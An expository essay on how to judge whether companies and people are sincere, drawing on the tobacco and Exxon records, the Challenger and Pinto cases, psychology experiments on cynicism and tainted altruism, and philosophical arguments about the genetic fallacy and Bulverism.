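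In 1963 the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In a 1969 memo, someone at the company wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

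The companies replied that the argument over addiction was partly about what the word meant. This had some basis, since the US Surgeon General had called smoking a habit in 1964 and an addiction only in 1988. But it does not explain why the companies' own lawyer had already used the word in 1963.

A harder problem is that the lawyer who wrote the 1963 memo was not the man who testified 31 years later. On appeal, the companies objected that the judge had combined what different employees knew to find an intention to deceive. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. It did not need to decide whether a company can intend something that no single person in it intends, because it found enough evidence that individual executives had known their statements were false.

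Tobacco companies also used true statements to mislead. British American Tobacco supported a liver foundation in Beijing in the hope of drawing health officials' attention from smoking to diseases such as hepatitis, according to research in the company's files cited by Bertrand and colleagues. Hepatitis is a serious disease, and the foundation's doctors may have been sincere, but the company's concern for public health was a pretence that only its private papers could have revealed.

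Exxon's records on climate change are good evidence of what its scientists knew, but less direct evidence of what its leaders believed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on how they were scored. On average, the forecasts predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, in line with those of independent scientists at the time.

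Exxon's leaders told the public something different. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, chief executive Lee Raymond said the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. The company later ran newspaper advertisements describing climate science as unsettled.

ExxonMobil answered that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. It also pointed to a 2019 case in New York, in which a judge cleared it of misleading investors and praised its employees' diligence. That case was about how the company had accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, so it did not settle whether the company had misled the public about the science. A better point in Exxon's favour is that its scientists published many of their forecasts in academic journals, so those forecasts were not secret.

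The accuracy of the forecasts is also less damning than it first appears, because nobody in 1982 could check them against the temperatures of 2020, and an executive who disliked them could have found real uncertainties to dwell on. It matters more whether the science reached the people who made the public statements. In 1982 an Exxon manager circulated a summary of it widely among the company's management and told them not to distribute it outside, so the company's leaders had easy access to its scientists' view. Raymond's statements were misleading either way, but the forecasts alone do not show whether he disbelieved his own scientists because it suited him or believed them and said otherwise.

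### Challenger and the Pinto

Documents can also make people look more calculating than they were. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Investigators soon learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching the night before because cold weather might stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged the advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

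The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over about nine years, she read NASA's records and the transcripts of investigators' interviews, and she came to reject the view that managers had calculated the danger and broken the rules. For instance, she had read that NASA repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction connected with the O-rings, and took this for a violation. She later learned that a waiver was a formal step, which officials took after engineers had reviewed a problem and judged the risk acceptable.

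NASA and Thiokol had gone through such reviews for years. The seals were not supposed to suffer any damage, but hot gas scorched some of them on early flights. Engineers studied the damage, worked out why it had not been dangerous and recommended flying again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who objected the night before the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier assessments that treated the damage as acceptable.

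Their argument that night was also weaker than it seems in hindsight. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), because a launch at that temperature had badly damaged the seals. But gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, so the NASA managers could reasonably ask whether cold was the cause. Nobody showed the managers a chart that included the flights without damage. It would have shown that seals were damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of the warmer ones.

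In Vaughan's account, the schedule still mattered because years of pressure to launch had influenced what everyone at NASA considered normal, so managers could respond to the pressure without ever weighing lives against dates. That night they expected the engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, instead of asking for proof that it was safe. Managers who sincerely believed the launch was an acceptable risk might not have believed it if the agency had gained from delays.

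Some critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had neglected power by emphasising culture, since people with authority overruled people with expertise. That fairly describes the last night, but it is compatible with Vaughan's main finding, because managers can misuse their authority while sincerely believing that their subordinates are too cautious.

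The Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1970, has an even worse reputation. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle and could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit the Pinto from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published part of an internal Ford memorandum that compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives that would be saved.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
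|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0m |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1m |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5m |
| All benefits | | | $49.5m |
| Vehicles modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5m |

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, found in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford's analysts made this calculation in 1973, years after the company had designed the Pinto, as part of its response to a proposed government regulation. Business students still learn that Ford used it to decide that it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn. The calculation covered all 12.5 million cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, including those of other manufacturers, and concerned fires after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions. The value of $200,000 for a life came from the regulator, and the memo did not estimate what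 Ford would have to pay victims in court.

Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about normal for a small car of its time. He did not clear Ford, though. The Pinto seems to have been worse than average for fires after rear-end collisions, and there was evidence that Ford had turned down inexpensive changes that would have made the fuel tank safer. A jury could reasonably hold the company responsible for that, but the document that made Ford notorious does not show managers trading Pinto drivers' lives for money.

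The calculation in the table resembles what a cynic would expect a greedy company to write, and few readers checked which vehicles or fires it covered. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with the filter firm's files. A spreadsheet that compares the cost of a recall with the number of children harmed might be a callous plan, or it might be a reply to a regulator who asked for that comparison.

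### Which records become public

Internal records such as the Mobil and Monsanto documents, the tobacco papers and the Pinto memo tend to become public when people already suspect a company of wrongdoing and sue it or look for someone to leak its papers. Bertrand and colleagues note that all their case studies came from court filings or from documents uncovered by campaigners and journalists. NASA's internal records on the O-rings became the subject of a public inquiry because a shuttle exploded. If a company tells the truth and nothing goes wrong, its emails usually stay private.

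For this reason, a list of exposed companies can't show how common insincerity is. Suppose 1,000 companies say they serve the public, and that lawsuits and leaks expose 30 of them as liars. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Few liars, often exposed | Many liars, seldom exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere companies | 60 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Chance that each is exposed | 50% | 5% |
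| Companies exposed | 30 | 30 |

The public would read about the same 30 scandals in either case. To decide which column is correct, an observer would need to know how often insincere companies escape exposure, and she can't learn that from the scandals.

Lawyers and journalists also choose which documents to show. A company may produce millions of documents in a lawsuit, and its opponents will quote the few that sound worst and its own lawyers the few that sound best. A careless joke by a junior employee can then seem to represent the whole company. The tobacco archive is more trustworthy in this respect, because legal settlements forced the companies to release millions of documents that anyone can now search. Researchers can check whether a damning memo was typical of its time, though they can't see what the companies destroyed or never wrote down.

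Selection does not weaken the finding in a well-documented case such as the tobacco executives' deceit, which lawsuits brought to light. But tobacco is not a representative sample of companies, nor is *Challenger* evidence that apparent wrongdoing is usually an honest error. Vaughan and Schwartz became well known partly because they overturned familiar stories, and a researcher who re-examined a scandal and found that the newspapers had been right would have attracted less notice.

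Researchers would need the private records of companies chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong to find out how common insincerity is. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they drew most of their mortgage managers from a conference list, but few companies would agree to share such records. Government archives that open after a fixed number of years are closer to such a sample because they cover uneventful years as well as scandalous ones. However, officials who know that strangers will one day read their papers may write with those readers in mind.

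## Experiments on cynicism about other people's motives

Many people believed the worst about the Pinto memorandum because it matched what they already thought of car companies. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people generally overestimate how self-interested others are. Some experiments have found a lot of unwarranted cynicism, while others suggest that people judge strangers fairly accurately and mainly overrate themselves. Nearly all of this research concerns judgements of individuals, such as blood donors, spouses or partners in a money game, so it is only indirect evidence about how people judge companies.

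### Whether people overestimate self-interest

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published five studies of how strongly people expect self-interest to influence others. In one, students said whether they would give blood, either unpaid or for $15, and estimated how many of their peers would. The newsletter Experimental History reports the results.

| | Would give for nothing | Would give for $15 | Difference |
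|---|---|---|---|
| What students said about themselves | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| What they predicted for their peers | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

Students expected the payment to matter three times as much to their peers as it did in their own answers, and its effect on their own answers was small enough to be due to chance. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 800 Americans and 799 Britons. These participants also overestimated the effect of payment, by nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, and overestimated how much people's views on smoking policy depend on whether they smoke.

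The first row of the table shows what students said they would do, though, and only about 3% of people actually give blood. As a forecast, the guess that 32% of peers would donate without pay was far too generous. Students may also have been wrong to think that money would hardly affect them, although a meta-analysis cited by Experimental History found no conclusive evidence that paying donors makes a difference. The smoking result is less open to this objection, because asking people is a reasonable way to learn their views on a policy.

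Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict what they and their peers would do in situations that called for some generosity or moral restraint, then observed people who faced those situations (described in Ylikoski 2022, *Understanding the norm of self-interest*). Participants overestimated how much moral concerns would influence their own behaviour, but were fairly accurate about their peers. If the filter director says that she would never exaggerate for money but her rivals would, she may be right about them and wrong about herself.

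Epley and Dunning suggested that both findings could be correct. People might predict others well when a selfish choice brings an immediate benefit, as in their own experiments, but overestimate self-interest when the benefit is more remote. However, this does not explain trust games, in which one player can hand money to another, who then decides whether to return a fair share or keep it. The second player would benefit immediately from keeping the money, yet people are still too cynical. Ylikoski reports that 80% to 90% of recipients typically honour the trust, while the first players expect only 45% to 60% to do so.

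People also overestimate how biased others are. In *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment* (1999), Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide the responsibility for good and bad results they had produced together, and to guess how others would divide it. Participants expected others to claim more of the credit than of the blame. But according to Ylikoski, people claimed too much responsibility for both. A husband who does this may remember his own part in the marriage better than his wife's, including the arguments he started. Someone who heard only his claims about the good times might wrongly conclude that he was vain.

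In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of common biases than the average person, a related pattern they called the bias blind spot. One explanation is that people feel they see the world as it is, so when somebody disagrees with them, they look for something that has distorted that person's view. They also look inward for signs of their own bias and find none, but judge other people's bias from their actions. The blind spot might explain why Babcock and colleagues' bargainers expected bias only from their opponents. But the gap between people's ratings of themselves and others does not show that they judge others too harshly, because they may only be judging themselves too leniently.

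*The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports two experiments in which people read short fictional stories and predicted what the main character would do. The 323 participants in the first experiment tended to expect characters to act on their worst motive. In the second experiment, with 967 participants, the effect appeared again with the original stories but not with new ones, so it may depend on details of the plot.

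Both experiments did find that participants thought the characters were more likely than themselves to do something morally bad. This is weak evidence of cynicism, since Epley and Dunning's participants would have given similar answers just by thinking too well of themselves. Because the characters were fictional, predictions about them can't be checked against actual behavior.

### How the belief survives contrary evidence

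*Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) calls it a paradox that so many people are cynical when cynicism is associated with so many bad outcomes. If most people honour trust, we might expect cynics to learn this from experience.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning suggest that experience gives one-sided feedback. People who trust someone and get cheated learn that they were wrong, but people who refuse to trust an honest person usually don't, because they never see how that person would have behaved. In an invented example, 100 newcomers to a town each lend money to a neighbour, and 85% of the neighbours are honest. The 85 lenders who are repaid keep lending and eventually learn the true rate. The other 15 stop lending and continue to believe that only 30% of neighbours are honest. The newcomers' average estimate is then about 77%, although none of them has made an obvious error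 in reasoning. The gap between 77% and 85% is much smaller than the one in trust games, so one-sided feedback may not be the whole explanation.

Safeguards can also hide people's honesty. Ylikoski points out that when a contract punishes cheating, each side can attribute the other's good behaviour to the contract. If inspectors tested the filter firm's products every month, customers could similarly give the inspectors all the credit for filters that worked. A working filter would then be weak evidence of the firm's motives, but customers might never see better evidence.

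Cynics may also provoke the behaviour they expect. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020), in *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both?*, analysed a survey of 53,333 people in 29 European and neighbouring countries. In 28 of the countries, people who felt that others treated them with little respect were more cynical. A separate study that followed people over four years found that cynicism and feeling disrespected each tended to lead to the other. In experiments, people became more cynical after recalling being disrespected, and they were more willing to disrespect someone who expressed cynical views. A cynic may therefore accurately remember bad treatment without realising that her own manner helped to cause it.

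Generous people sometimes hide their generosity too. Miller argued that people find selfish explanations more believable than unselfish ones, since someone who admits to a selfish motive has no obvious reason to lie. To avoid suspicion, a volunteer might say she helps because it is fun or will look good on her CV. Ylikoski describes research by Miller and two colleagues on charities that offer a small product, such as a candle, in return for a donation. These charities raise more than those that only ask for help. The researchers' explanation is that the candle lets donors act on their compassion while appearing to make an ordinary purchase.

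Later experiments cast some doubt on this. Suggesting how much to give had much the same effect as the candle, so donors may just take the candle as a sign of what size of gift is appropriate. But if Miller and his colleagues are right, some people give insincere justifications that make them look more selfish than they are, and a cynic would mistake these for evidence of selfishness.

People interpret good and bad behaviour differently. Critcher and Dunning (2011), in *No Good Deed Goes Unquestioned*, told participants that a certain kind of selfless behaviour was common. Participants then decided that the behaviour reflected more self-interest than they had thought, although the information should have improved their view of human nature.

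The next two studies used Bayes' rule to work out how much self-interest people should see in an action, given what they already believed. Suppose a woman thinks that half of her colleagues care mainly about themselves. She believes that 20% of these self-interested colleagues would agree to spend a Saturday helping at a homeless shelter, compared with 60% of the others. If a colleague agrees to help, then by her own beliefs the chance that he is self-interested is:

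P(self-interested | helps) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

If he refuses, the same calculation with 80% and 40% gives 67%. The table compares these figures with the answers of someone who reasons as Critcher and Dunning's participants did. All the numbers are invented.

| What the colleague does | Chance that he is self-interested, by her own beliefs | Chance she actually gives |
|---|---|---|
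| Agrees to help | 25% | 40% |
| Refuses | 67% | 67% |

Participants saw about as much self-interest in selfish actions as their starting beliefs implied, but too much in selfless ones. The test only compares the woman's conclusions with her own starting beliefs, so nobody needs to know why the colleague really helped. She could defend her 40% by saying that she forgot, when she gave the first figures, that helping would impress the boss. But then her starting beliefs were wrong, and she may have revised them only because she went looking for a selfish motive.

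In the last study, participants read about real philanthropists whom the news media had praised. The longer they considered why these people had given money, the more cynical they became. They may have noticed real benefits to the donors, such as a better reputation. However, almost any good deed brings some benefit to the person doing it, so anyone who looks for a selfish motive will probably find a possible one. Few people make the same effort to find an unselfish motive for a selfish act. If the filter director gave free filters to a school, an observer might quickly think of the publicity, but if she refused, the same observer probably wouldn't wonder whether she was saving them for a hospital.

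### Good deeds that also pay

People can also disapprove of a good deed because it benefits the person who does it, even when they know exactly what the motive was. In an experiment in *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Participants rated his morality lower when he helped at the shelter (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9) than when he helped at the coffee shop (5.62), even though only the shelter work did any good.

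A third group read both stories, rated the two men about equally moral, and considered the work at the shelter more beneficial. So people do not seem to endorse the harsher judgement when they see the two cases side by side.

Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated two of the experiments with 501 Americans. In one, participants read about a shop owner called Mulberry who spent several million dollars to improve his company's reputation, either by giving the money to a children's hospital or by advertising. Some participants also read a reminder that he could have chosen the other option. The table shows how favourably participants rated him on the same scale.

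| How Mulberry spent the money | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gave it to a children's hospital | 5.28 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising | 6.76 | 5.58 |

Without a reminder, participants preferred the man who bought advertising, and the difference was larger than in the original experiment. With a reminder, they preferred the man who gave to the hospital. Newman and Cain think this is because a donation makes people think of a purer donor who would have wanted nothing in return, while an advertising campaign does not make them think of charity unless somebody mentions it.

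Another explanation is that people dislike what looks like deceit. Alcala and colleagues found that participants rated Mulberry as more deceptive when he gave to the hospital (5.06) than when he advertised (3.36). An advertisement's purpose is obvious, whereas a donor who wants publicity may hope that people will mistake his motive. It is reasonable to hold that against him, but it is odd that a reminder about advertising then makes him seem better than the advertiser.

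These experiments show that people may give a mixed motive less credit than a purely selfish one. If the filter director admits that the school donation will help sales, people may think worse of her than if she had bought a billboard. If she keeps quiet and they find out, they may call her deceptive. The experiments do not show that people overestimate self-interest, because the stories stated the selfish motive outright.

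The penalty can also lead people to turn down help for a good cause. In a second experiment by Newman and Cain, participants imagined hiring one of two fundraisers. One charged a flat $10,000, while the other charged 5% of what he raised but often raised much more. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 for their cause before they would hire the more expensive fundraiser, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation. The sums were imaginary, so participants lost no money of their own.

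### What cynics gain

A person who assumes the worst about others may seem intelligent. In *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019), 195 Americans read about a cynic and an idealist and chose which of them should do various tasks. They gave the cynic 70% of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6% of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Even participants who were not cynical themselves made the same choices.

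The wording may have helped the cynic, since he was described as scrutinising the motives behind apparently selfless acts. His share of the intellectual tasks fell to 56% in a second study, which described the other person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic" and left out the social tasks. But German students who saw nothing except two people's questionnaire answers still gave the more cynical person 62% of the intellectual tasks.

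Large surveys show the opposite of what these participants assumed. Among 9,197 German adults, those who scored higher on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and similar skills were less cynical. The correlation was modest, at −0.25, and accounts for only about 6% of the differences in cynicism between people. It remained after Stavrova and Ehlebracht allowed for income, personality and other characteristics. In another German sample, teenagers who did better on an ability test were less cynical one to seven years later.

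Stavrova and Ehlebracht compared about 190,000 people in 30 countries. People with stronger skills were more cynical in countries with a lot of corruption than elsewhere. People with weaker skills tended to be cynical wherever they lived. The researchers suggest that constant suspicion may be a sensible defence for someone who finds it hard to tell when others are cheating. The surveys measured what respondents thought of people in general, so they do not show whether cynics are better or worse at detecting a particular lie.

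If cynicism makes people look clever, they have a reason to sound more cynical than they are. An experiment by Molnár and Heintz (2015), in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, is consistent with this. One player in each pair chose how to divide some money. For example, she could take 600 units and give her partner 300, or take 500 and give her partner 700. Without knowing which she had chosen, the partner could accept her decision or take a sure amount instead. The partner's choices revealed how likely he thought she was to be generous. If *S* is the sure amount at which he stops accepting her decision, and he is neutral about risk, then:

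P(generous) = (S − 300) / (700 − 300)

A partner who switched at 500 units must have thought there was a 50% chance that she had been generous. On average, the partners' choices implied that they underestimated other people's generosity. When the researchers asked the participants directly how many people out of 100 had made each choice, their answers were even more cynical. The researchers paid for the choices but not for the direct answers, so people may have taken less care over the answers. Even so, people's cynical remarks may exaggerate how selfish they expect others to be.

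Cynicism can also serve as an excuse. A customer who wants to avoid paying the filter firm's bill will find it easier to do so if he believes the firm is cheating him. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues tested this idea in Argentina in 2015 with a "corruption game". Two players start with the same number of tokens, and one decides how many to take from the other. Her partner decides whether to accept a side payment that enriches him but makes the tokens less valuable. If she expects him to be corrupt, she can tell herself it is fair to take more. Players whom the researchers allowed to take more tokens thought their partners were more likely to be corrupt.

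Di Tella and colleagues concluded that people think badly of others to justify taking from them. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber had begun testing the same idea with a different game before they learned of this work (*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, 2019). In their game, Ann and Bob each start with 10 units. Ann can take any amount of Bob's money, and then Bob can use what he has left to take some of hers, paying half a unit for each unit he takes. If Ann takes 6 units, she has 16 and he has 4. He can spend those 4 to take 8 from her, leaving them with 8 each. If she takes all 10, he can't take anything back.

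This gives a greedy Ann a good excuse, because she can say that she took Bob's money before he could take hers. But players in Ann's position did not expect Bob to be greedier than neutral observers did, and both groups' predictions were close to what players in Bob's position did.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues found that these two seemingly conflicting results are compatible. In the data from Argentina, players who could take a lot were roughly right about their partners, while players who could take only a little were too trusting. The researchers then repeated the corruption game in Switzerland with more participants and added predictions from neutral observers. Players who could take more were again less positive about their partners, but they were no more cynical than the observers, or than the facts warranted.

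They explain this with two opposing motives. Ann wants to think Bob is bad, because that would excuse her for taking his money. She also wants to think he is good, because then she can be glad about whatever he ends up with. When she can take very little, she needs the excuse less and can think well of him. As she becomes able to take more, her wish for an excuse offsets some of this optimism.

So the customer who wants to avoid his bill may think worse of the filter firm because of the bill and still be right about the firm. His belief would be sincere but motivated, like the director's belief about lead. These experiments are good evidence that people's interests influence how much they trust others, but they do not show that self-serving cynics think worse of others than a neutral person would.

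### Believing interested people too readily

People can also expect too little self-interest from others. *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts* reviews both errors and describes the failure to think about other people's interests as common and harmful. Too much cynicism can also make people miss deals that a little more trust would have made possible.

A bargaining problem by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman shows how this failure can lose money. Suppose the filter firm wants to buy a smaller rival. Each of the rival's shares is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the filter firm. The owner knows the value, but the firm does not. An offer of $60 a share might seem sensible, since the shares are worth $50 on average to the owner and so $75 to the firm.

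But the owner will accept $60 only if the shares are worth $60 or less to him. When he accepts, they are worth $30 to him on average and $45 to the firm, which has therefore overpaid by $15. For any offer *b*, the average value to the firm when the owner accepts is:

1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b

The firm loses a quarter of its offer on average, so it should offer nothing. Most people who try this problem nevertheless make an offer, often between $50 and $75. They could avoid the mistake by asking why the owner would say yes, without having to think he is a bad person.

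Children gradually learn to consider whether a statement serves the speaker's interests. In the experiments in *The Development of Cynicism*, children heard stories in which characters said things that either suited their own interests or went against them. Older children were less inclined to believe a statement when it suited the character's interests, but the youngest children did not make this adjustment. When a self-interested statement turned out to be wrong, sixth graders, aged about 11 or 12, accepted that the speaker might have lied or been biased. Younger children did not accept bias as an explanation. People seem to learn to recognise insincere justifications before sincere but motivated ones.

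Adults know about both but often don't allow for them enough. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it more closely and then suggest a figure. The researchers paid the guessers for accuracy but paid some advisers more if the guess was high. In one version, the guessers learned how their adviser was paid.

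Disclosing the conflict of interest made the guessers less accurate. Advisers exaggerated more when the guessers knew about their incentive, and the guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. To illustrate the experiment's pattern with invented numbers, suppose a jar holds $20. An adviser whose incentive is secret might suggest $24, and a guesser who trusts her would be $4 too high. If the guesser knows about the incentive, the adviser might suggest $28, and a guesser who takes off $2 would still be $6 too high.

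Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have expected guessers to discount their advice and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt that exaggerating was fair once they had given a warning, which would make the disclosure itself a self-serving justification. For example, a filter company that printed "we profit from sales of this product" on every leaflet might feel freer to exaggerate the danger from lead.

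This experiment and the research on cynicism measure different things, so their results are compatible even though they seem to point in opposite directions. Someone can believe that people are mostly selfish and still forget to apply this when an adviser gives her a number. A customer might therefore make both mistakes about the filter director, dismissing her gift to the school as a publicity stunt and then repeating her claim that 20% of local taps are dangerous.

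### From individuals to institutions

At least one of these experiments, Newman and Cain's last study, asked people to judge a real company. In it, 206 adults read about the clothing company Gap, which in 2006 had promised half of the profits from a range of products to the fight against HIV/AIDS and malaria. Each of four groups read a little more than the one before and rated the company from 1 to 9. "Liking" combines how much people liked and trusted Gap with how willing they were to buy its products.

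| What participants read | Liking | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| General information about Gap | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| Also that half of the profits went to charity | 5.91 | 7.12 |
| Also that Gap kept the other half | 5.16 | 5.93 |
| Also that Gap did not have to give anything | 5.83 | 6.91 |

Gap lost almost all the moral credit it had gained from giving half the profits to charity when participants read explicitly that it kept the other half, though anyone who knew about the donation could have worked that out. These participants did not consider Gap less moral than the group who had read nothing about charity. They liked it less on average than that group, but the statistical test compared them with the other three groups combined, so the evidence for this difference is weaker.

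The groups did not differ reliably in how selfish and manipulative they rated Gap. Mentioning the profit made people approve of the company less, but there was no clear sign that it changed what they thought about its motives.

Bad publicity about one fundraising company seems to have had much greater consequences. Newman and Cain describe how Daniel Pallotta's firm raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. When the public learned that it was a business and that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, he faced heavy criticism and the company soon collapsed. According to Pallotta, the proceeds of one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million. Some of this loss may have come from losing an experienced organiser rather than from donors' anger. Some critics may have objected only to the size of his salary.

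Neither case shows whether people overestimate self-interest in companies. In a trust game, researchers can compare what people expect from a partner with what partners do, but they would need a similar standard for a company's motives. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that about 6% of corporate charity is political. Asking the public to guess that figure could provide a rough comparison, but only for political motives in charitable giving.

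People may judge companies differently from individuals. They often use their own feelings to predict what other people will do. Molnár and Heintz found that participants who were generous themselves expected more generosity from others. Feelings are a less useful guide to a company's behaviour, because people have no experience of being a company. A company also has to earn money to survive, so an expectation of self-interest that would be cynical about a neighbour might be accurate about a filter firm.

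On the other hand, some of the causes of cynicism could be stronger for companies. A large firm's good deeds nearly always benefit the firm, so a person who looks for a selfish motive will easily find one. Feedback may also be more one-sided. A customer who refuses to buy a filter because he distrusts the firm will not find out whether the filter works, but he will hear if the firm ends up in court.

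## Whether a suspect motive counts against an argument

An observer may be right that the filter director only warns people about lead because she sells filters, but her motive doesn't show whether the pipes contain lead. If he concludes from it that her warning is false, he commits what philosophers call the "genetic fallacy", the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how somebody came to hold it.

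### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis's essay *Bulverism* (1941), which appears in *God in the Dock*, is the best-known complaint about explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are. Lewis invented a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father is arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. The boy realises that he need never refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponents are wrong and go straight to explaining how they became so silly.

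Lewis objects that we should find out whether a belief is wrong before using a motive to explain it. Suppose a man believes that he has a lot of money in the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can only find out by doing the sums. The man's wishes matter only if he turns out to be wrong, in which case they may help to explain his mistake.

Lewis also pointed out that both sides can accuse each other of having suspect motives. A critic of Christianity can say that comfortable clergymen had a strong motive to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. A believer can answer that modern people have a strong motive to hope that the morality they are rejecting has no basis. Similarly, the filter director gains if people fear the tap water, and the water company gains if they trust it. Having an interest in a view can't make it false, because then the water would be neither dangerous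 nor safe.

### Arguments and testimony

Lewis's bank example works because the friend can do the sums himself. When people can't check a claim, they have to rely on someone's word or judgement, and then it matters whether that person has an interest in the answer.

Kelly gives the example of Plato, who held that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. One would expect this view from a philosopher and from few other people, so it is natural to suspect Plato of bias. But he also gave a complicated argument for it, which anyone can go through step by step. His profession is a good reason to read that argument carefully, just as Schwitzgebel and Ellis's readers had good reason to look for a flaw in the ice-cream lobby's study, but it is not itself a flaw in the argument.

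In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) takes a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which someone's judgement is all there is to go on. At a contest for young musicians, a man in the audience says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. He turns out to be Aksel's father. Most parents can't judge their own children's playing impartially, so his opinion deserves less weight than a stranger's.

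Suppose a woman arrived too late to hear two musicians, Aksel and Kirsten, and thinks each is equally likely to have played better. A stranger who heard both would name Aksel 80% of the time if Aksel had played better and 20% of the time if he hadn't. Aksel's father would name him 95% of the time if he had and 90% of the time if he hadn't. With these invented figures, her confidence that Aksel played better should rise from 50% to 80% if the stranger names him, but only to about 51% if his father does. The father's bias makes his opinion very weak evidence that Aksel played better, but it doesn't make it evidence that Kirsten did.

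Many arguments fall between these two cases. A reader of the filter firm's leaflet can see whether its conclusion follows from the three bad samples it describes, but she has to trust the firm to have mentioned any others. Kelly notes that an account can be entirely true and still biased. The people who give it may be unbiased, as Ballantyne observes of expert witnesses. A sensible juror knows that lawyers look for experts who support their side, so she may discount the experts' evidence even if each of them is honest.

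### What it takes to discount an opponent

Ballantyne asks when someone can reasonably dismiss as biased an opponent who is about as clever and well informed as they are. He considers four ways an observer might reason.

| How the observer reasons | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| I am right, so she is wrong. She is as able and well informed as I am, so she must be biased. | He could dismiss anyone in this way, including people who know far more than he does. |
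| The evidence is conclusive, and she has seen it but still disagrees. | This works against people who think the Earth is flat, but few disputes have such clear evidence. |
| Her position tends to bias people, and I know of nothing that would correct for it. | He may be wrong about what biases people, or may not have looked for anything that corrects for it. |
| I am not biased and one of us must be, so she is. | He usually can't tell whether he is biased. |

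The philosopher Richard Fumerton has reasoned in the last of these ways. He wrote that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, which lets him discount their disagreement to some extent. Ballantyne replies that the bias blind spot would make almost anyone feel the same. He compares Fumerton to a pilot flying at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She needs an oxygen detector before she can trust her fuel calculations, however sound they seem to her.

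It is hard to find a reliable way to detect one's own bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's first judgement, which seemed to help the bargainers in Babcock and colleagues' study. But Ballantyne cites research in which people who tried harder to think of opposing arguments sometimes became more convinced that they had been right.

The case against Aksel's father relies on the third kind of reasoning. It would fail if he were a professional contest judge who had trained himself not to favour his own students. An observer therefore needs some reason to think that no such safeguard applies, and Ballantyne doubts that people often check. They tend to look for what might have misled an opponent rather than anything that might have kept her honest. They also tend to explain other people's behaviour by character rather than circumstances. When a cyclist crashes, they may assume he is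 reckless, though he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment.

The observer should also check whether his reasoning applies to himself. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) recalls a university colleague who doubted that he could teach the ethics of abortion fairly, because he opposed it. When he asked whether she had the same doubt about teachers who supported abortion rights, she said that was different and went back to her office.

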